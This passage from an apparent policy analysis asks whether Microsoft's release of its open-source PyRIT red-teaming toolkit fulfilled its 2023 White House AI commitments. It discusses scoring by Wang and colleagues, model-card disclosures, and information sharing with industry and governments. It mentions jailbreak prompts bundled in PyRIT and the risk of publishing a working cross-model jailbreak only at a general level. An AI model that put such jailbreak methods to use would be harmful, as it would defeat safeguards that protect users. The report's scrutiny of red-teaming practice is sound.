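Microsoft's testing of tool use is also limited. Its *MAI Thinking 1* page warns that the company has not evaluated the model for fully autonomous use on untrusted content without human oversight or other controls. An example of such use would be an agent that reads strangers' emails and acts on them. The warning is reasonable and helpful, but customers who use the model this way can't rely on Microsoft's testing.

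For its specialised image generators, Microsoft identified the key risks as explicit violence, nudity and child safety, which makes sense for systems that produce only pictures. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a specialised model for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, is closer to the dangers that worried the White House. Microsoft AI's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* reports that using the model for most of the work in Microsoft's vulnerability scanner raised the scanner's score on CyberGym, a test with more than 1,500 tasks, from 88.4% to 95.95%. Attackers could use the same skill, so the result is useful evidence about a dangerous capability. But the test measures how well the system finds flaws, not whether a malicious user could get round the model's safeguards. The card describes these evaluations as internal, although some of the benchmarks come from outside Microsoft.

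#### Disclosure

Microsoft has published much more about MAI-Thinking-1 than it revealed about any system when it launched PyRIT. The technical report is more than 100 pages long and includes safety evaluations as well as the chapter on red-teaming. The model card is less detailed. It refers readers to the technical report for safety results, and several of its fields, including the one for the acceptable use policy, contain only a note that "the provider has not supplied this information". Together, the two documents are broadly the kind of documentation that Microsoft pledged in 2023.

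The company has also published a transparency report every year since 2024. In the latest, Microsoft says its AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. That count is separate from the 100 products in the January 2025 account and from the team's earlier count of operations with PyRIT, and none of these counts can replace results for a named model.

Published results also need an explanation of how the testers produced them. Microsoft researchers have found "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in evaluations where one AI system judges another. Many of PyRIT's scorers work by having one AI system judge another. If Microsoft used PyRIT on a model, it could publish the version it tested, the attacks it ran, the scorer's error rate and the number of successful attacks. PyRIT stores the prompts and replies, so Microsoft would have most of the data for such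 a report.

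## Which promises does publishing the tool itself keep?

By publishing PyRIT, Microsoft kept its promises to advance red-teaming research and support testing tools. The release did much less to fulfill the promise to share information about risks, because it gave outsiders a method but no findings.

### Who connected PyRIT to the commitments

When Microsoft launched PyRIT in February 2024, it didn't mention the White House or the commitments it had made seven months earlier. Its phrase "ongoing commitment to democratize securing AI" referred to its own investments in red-teaming since 2019. It said it had created PyRIT because it believed "the sharing of AI red teaming resources across the industry raises all boats".

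The AI Red Team later gave a more practical reason for developing the tool. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), the team wrote that Microsoft was building too many new products to test them all by hand.

In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft presents open-source tools as part of its contribution to the wider AI industry. It lists RAMPART, which runs on top of PyRIT, among its defences against adversarial manipulation. Its summary of the AI Red Team's year mentions "tool-based" testing but doesn't name PyRIT.

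Wang and colleagues, not Microsoft's launch post, connected PyRIT to the commitments, citing it when they scored Microsoft on red-teaming. The post therefore gives no grounds for accusing Microsoft of passing off the release as proof that it had kept its word. But a company can keep a promise without mentioning it, so the release still needs checking against what Microsoft promised.

### Does a free tool count as sharing information?

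The best argument that publishing PyRIT keeps a promise comes from the part of commitment 2 about shared standards and best practices, which mentions future standards on red-teaming. Anyone who downloads PyRIT can see how Microsoft's testers combine an attacker model with a scorer, and can copy the method. Microsoft also published demonstrations, held a webinar with the Cloud Security Alliance and encouraged other companies to try the tool on their own systems. For a new red team, working code is probably more useful than a document recommending repeated testing.

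PyRIT could also make findings easier to share. Its memory component stores the conversations from a test, and Microsoft said at launch that this helps people share them. Two companies using PyRIT could compare their records without first agreeing on a format.

However, PyRIT is not a standard, because it leaves users to decide which tests to run and what result is good enough. One company could send 50 mild prompts and another 5,000 hostile ones, and both could truthfully say they had tested with PyRIT. In its own 2023 pledges, Microsoft promised to help develop recommended standards that would be "clear, definite, and capable of being evaluated independently by third parties". PyRIT could help people run tests under such a standard, but someone still has to write that standard.

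The release is even weaker evidence for the other part of commitment 2, which concerns safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to circumvent safeguards. PyRIT's code contains no findings about Microsoft's models. The first version included jailbreak prompts, but Microsoft described them as well known and publicly available. They helped beginners get started, but other AI companies learned nothing new from them about how attackers get round safeguards.

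Suppose Microsoft's red team discovers a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. If it warns those companies, it shares the kind of information commitment 2 describes. It could also add the jailbreak to PyRIT, which would warn everyone but give attackers a working method before the companies had fixed the problem. Microsoft pledged in 2023 not to publish vulnerability information that might put customers, suppliers, partners or competitors in imminent danger. It therefore has to share some of the most valuable information privately rather than through an open-source tool.

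Microsoft's 2026 report describes a public dataset of more than 200,000 attack prompts, which the company helped produce alongside a technique for detecting instructions hidden in content a model reads. Releasing that dataset comes closer to the promise to share information on attempts to circumvent safeguards than releasing PyRIT's original code did.

### How Microsoft scored on information sharing

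Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft 75% for information sharing, but PyRIT did not contribute to that score. The average was 50%. Amazon, Google and Meta also scored 75%, while Anthropic and OpenAI scored 100%.

| Indicator | Microsoft's result | Companies that passed | Reason for Microsoft's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares information with other companies | Pass | 7 of 16 | It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum |
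| Shares information with government | Fail | 2 of 16 | No evidence of a channel for information about its own models |
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism | Pass | 16 of 16 | It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and the US AI Safety Institute Consortium |
| The forum shares information on risks | Pass | 7 of 16 | The Frontier Model Forum does this |

Every company passed the third indicator by belonging to the consortium, a group convened by NIST. Wang and colleagues did not treat membership as proof of sharing information on risks, because they found no sign that the consortium handled sensitive information. They did accept membership of the Frontier Model Forum as proof of this, and of sharing with other companies. Microsoft's 75% is therefore weak evidence about what information it shared with these bodies, though it is good evidence that it joined the right ones.

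#### Is the rule fair to open-source work?

Under the scoring rule, only information beyond public disclosure counts as sharing with other companies, so publishing PyRIT could not have earned Microsoft a point for information sharing. Meta had argued that it kept this commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for this under public reporting, but not under information sharing. Meta still scored 75% on information sharing because, like Microsoft, it belonged to the Frontier Model Forum.

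The rule makes sense because Commitment 6 already covers public reports, and a company could otherwise claim credit twice for one publication. Private channels are also needed for warnings that would be dangerous to publish.

But commitment 2 doesn't say that the information must be private, and other companies and governments can read public information. Requiring privacy would give a company less credit for sharing a useful resource with the whole world than for sharing it with a few forum members.

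The rule also seems to have been hard to apply consistently. Adobe failed on sharing information with other companies because its work with an industry coalition on the origins of digital media didn't appear to involve sharing more than public information. IBM passed because it belonged to the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, although Wang and colleagues gave no evidence that the group's members exchanged private information.

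A fairer rule would consider what a company shares as well as who receives it. A warning about a new kind of attack would count whether it was public or private. PyRIT would earn some credit for spreading good practice, but it still wouldn't count as sharing information on risks. Changing the rule would therefore help open-source work in general more than it would help Microsoft's case for PyRIT.

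#### What has changed with governments

Wang and colleagues failed Microsoft on sharing information with government because they found no evidence that it shared non-public information about its own models. The federal government buys Microsoft's services, but the company had not disclosed what it tells officials during procurement. Only Anthropic and OpenAI passed, because their agreements gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models for risk assessment.

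Microsoft now has a similar arrangement through its 2026 agreements with the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and with the UK's AI Security Institute. It has also begun research with the US centre on detecting techniques that compromise AI agents, and it partners with institutes in Australia and Singapore on evaluation research.

If Wang and colleagues scored the companies again today, Microsoft would probably earn the missing point for its US agreement. With no other changes, its information-sharing score would rise to 100% and its overall score from 73.3% to 76.7%. Its case would be stronger if it named the models it had given to evaluators, since Anthropic and OpenAI earned their points for providing new models before and after release. PyRIT would not contribute to the improvement, which would come from Microsoft's agreements with governments.

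### Promises that fit the release better

PyRIT fits well with the clause in commitment 1 on advancing red-teaming research. Microsoft published both the code and a paper explaining it, and outside researchers have since added attack methods and built on the tool. Much of PyRIT is engineering that makes known techniques reusable, rather than new science. But shared tools help a young field because researchers can repeat each other's tests instead of writing everything from scratch.

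The release earned Microsoft no credit for this clause because Wang and colleagues included no indicator for it. Microsoft's 33% score for red-teaming covers only testing and leaves out the part of commitment 1 where PyRIT is most relevant.

Commitment 7, on research into societal risks, is another good fit. Among other things, companies "commit generally" to advancing AI safety research. Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft the point for safety research because of tools it had released through Azure, citing its 2023 announcement of new safety features for the Azure OpenAI Service. They also credited Amazon and Meta for safety tools, and Nvidia for an open-source toolkit for building safer chatbots. PyRIT is an open-source toolkit for testing chatbots, so it would almost certainly have qualified too.

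PyRIT's release couldn't have raised Microsoft's score, because the company already had the point. The release is good evidence that Microsoft kept this part of commitment 7, but the promise was easy to keep. Wang and colleagues found it so vague that they gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, and they questioned whether promises this general mean much.

The closest match is in the cybersecurity section of Microsoft's own pledges, where the company promised to "assist in and encourage the creation and adoption of testing frameworks" that check AI systems for properties such as security. PyRIT is such a framework, and Microsoft created it, released it for free and encouraged others to use it. PyRIT also helps to keep a broader promise in the second pledge, to support the development of testing and evaluation tools.

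Publishing PyRIT does not keep Microsoft's seventh pledge, which was to take part in "an approved multistakeholder exchange of information" about critical threats to highly capable models. Microsoft wrote that companies and governments would need to share information promptly about threats and ways to reduce them, but it did not say who would approve the exchange. The Frontier Model Forum and the agreements with governments are much more relevant to this pledge.

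### Would Microsoft have released PyRIT anyway?

Microsoft could have kept these promises without changing its plans. A company that promises to continue something and then does so has kept its word, even if the promise made no difference. Some of Microsoft's pledges are explicitly promises to continue existing work. The first begins by saying Microsoft "will continue to test its AI systems".

Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023), posted on the day of the White House announcement, said that the commitments built on strong existing work and that by making them the company was "expanding its safe and responsible AI practices". PyRIT looks more like a continuation of existing work than an expansion prompted by the White House, since the red team had begun writing the scripts in 2022.

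Microsoft decided to publish PyRIT later, and the commitments could have influenced that decision, since a red team can use its own scripts for years without publishing them. But Microsoft had already released Counterfit, its earlier red-teaming tool, in 2021, so it had the idea of publishing such tools before it made the commitments.

Microsoft also had commercial reasons to publish. In its 2025 transparency report, it wrote that it had found building trustworthy AI to be "good for business", and PyRIT now supports a service on the company's cloud platform. The commitments may have led Microsoft to release the tool sooner or put more staff on it, but there is no public evidence of either. An internal plan or budget that cited the commitments would be much better evidence than the seven-month gap between the announcement and the release.

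The same uncertainty applies to the commitments as a whole. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who later worked on the scoring study with Wang, said in Heikkilä's 2024 article that it was unclear whether companies would have taken the same steps anyway. As a partial remedy, Wang and colleagues later suggested that companies could publish a report six months after making a commitment, setting out what they had done, to help outsiders judge whether the promise had changed their behaviour.

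The companies' scores can't show whether the commitments changed their behavior. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 42.5% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had at least 15 months to act before the scoring, so the gap probably isn't the effect of signing first. Wang and colleagues think a likelier explanation is that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments better. Microsoft fits that explanation well, since it already had a red team and had published a tool in 2021.

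There is a stronger case that the commitments influenced the Frontier Model Forum. In its pledges of 19 July 2023, Microsoft described a "focused forum" on evaluation standards, with Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic and OpenAI as partners. The four companies launched the Forum a week later. They may have wanted such a body anyway, but in this case a written promise came just before the action. The Forum's existence doesn't show whether companies were sharing enough information. A year after the announcement, according to Wang and colleagues' summary, Heikkilä found less evidence of progress on information sharing than on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking.
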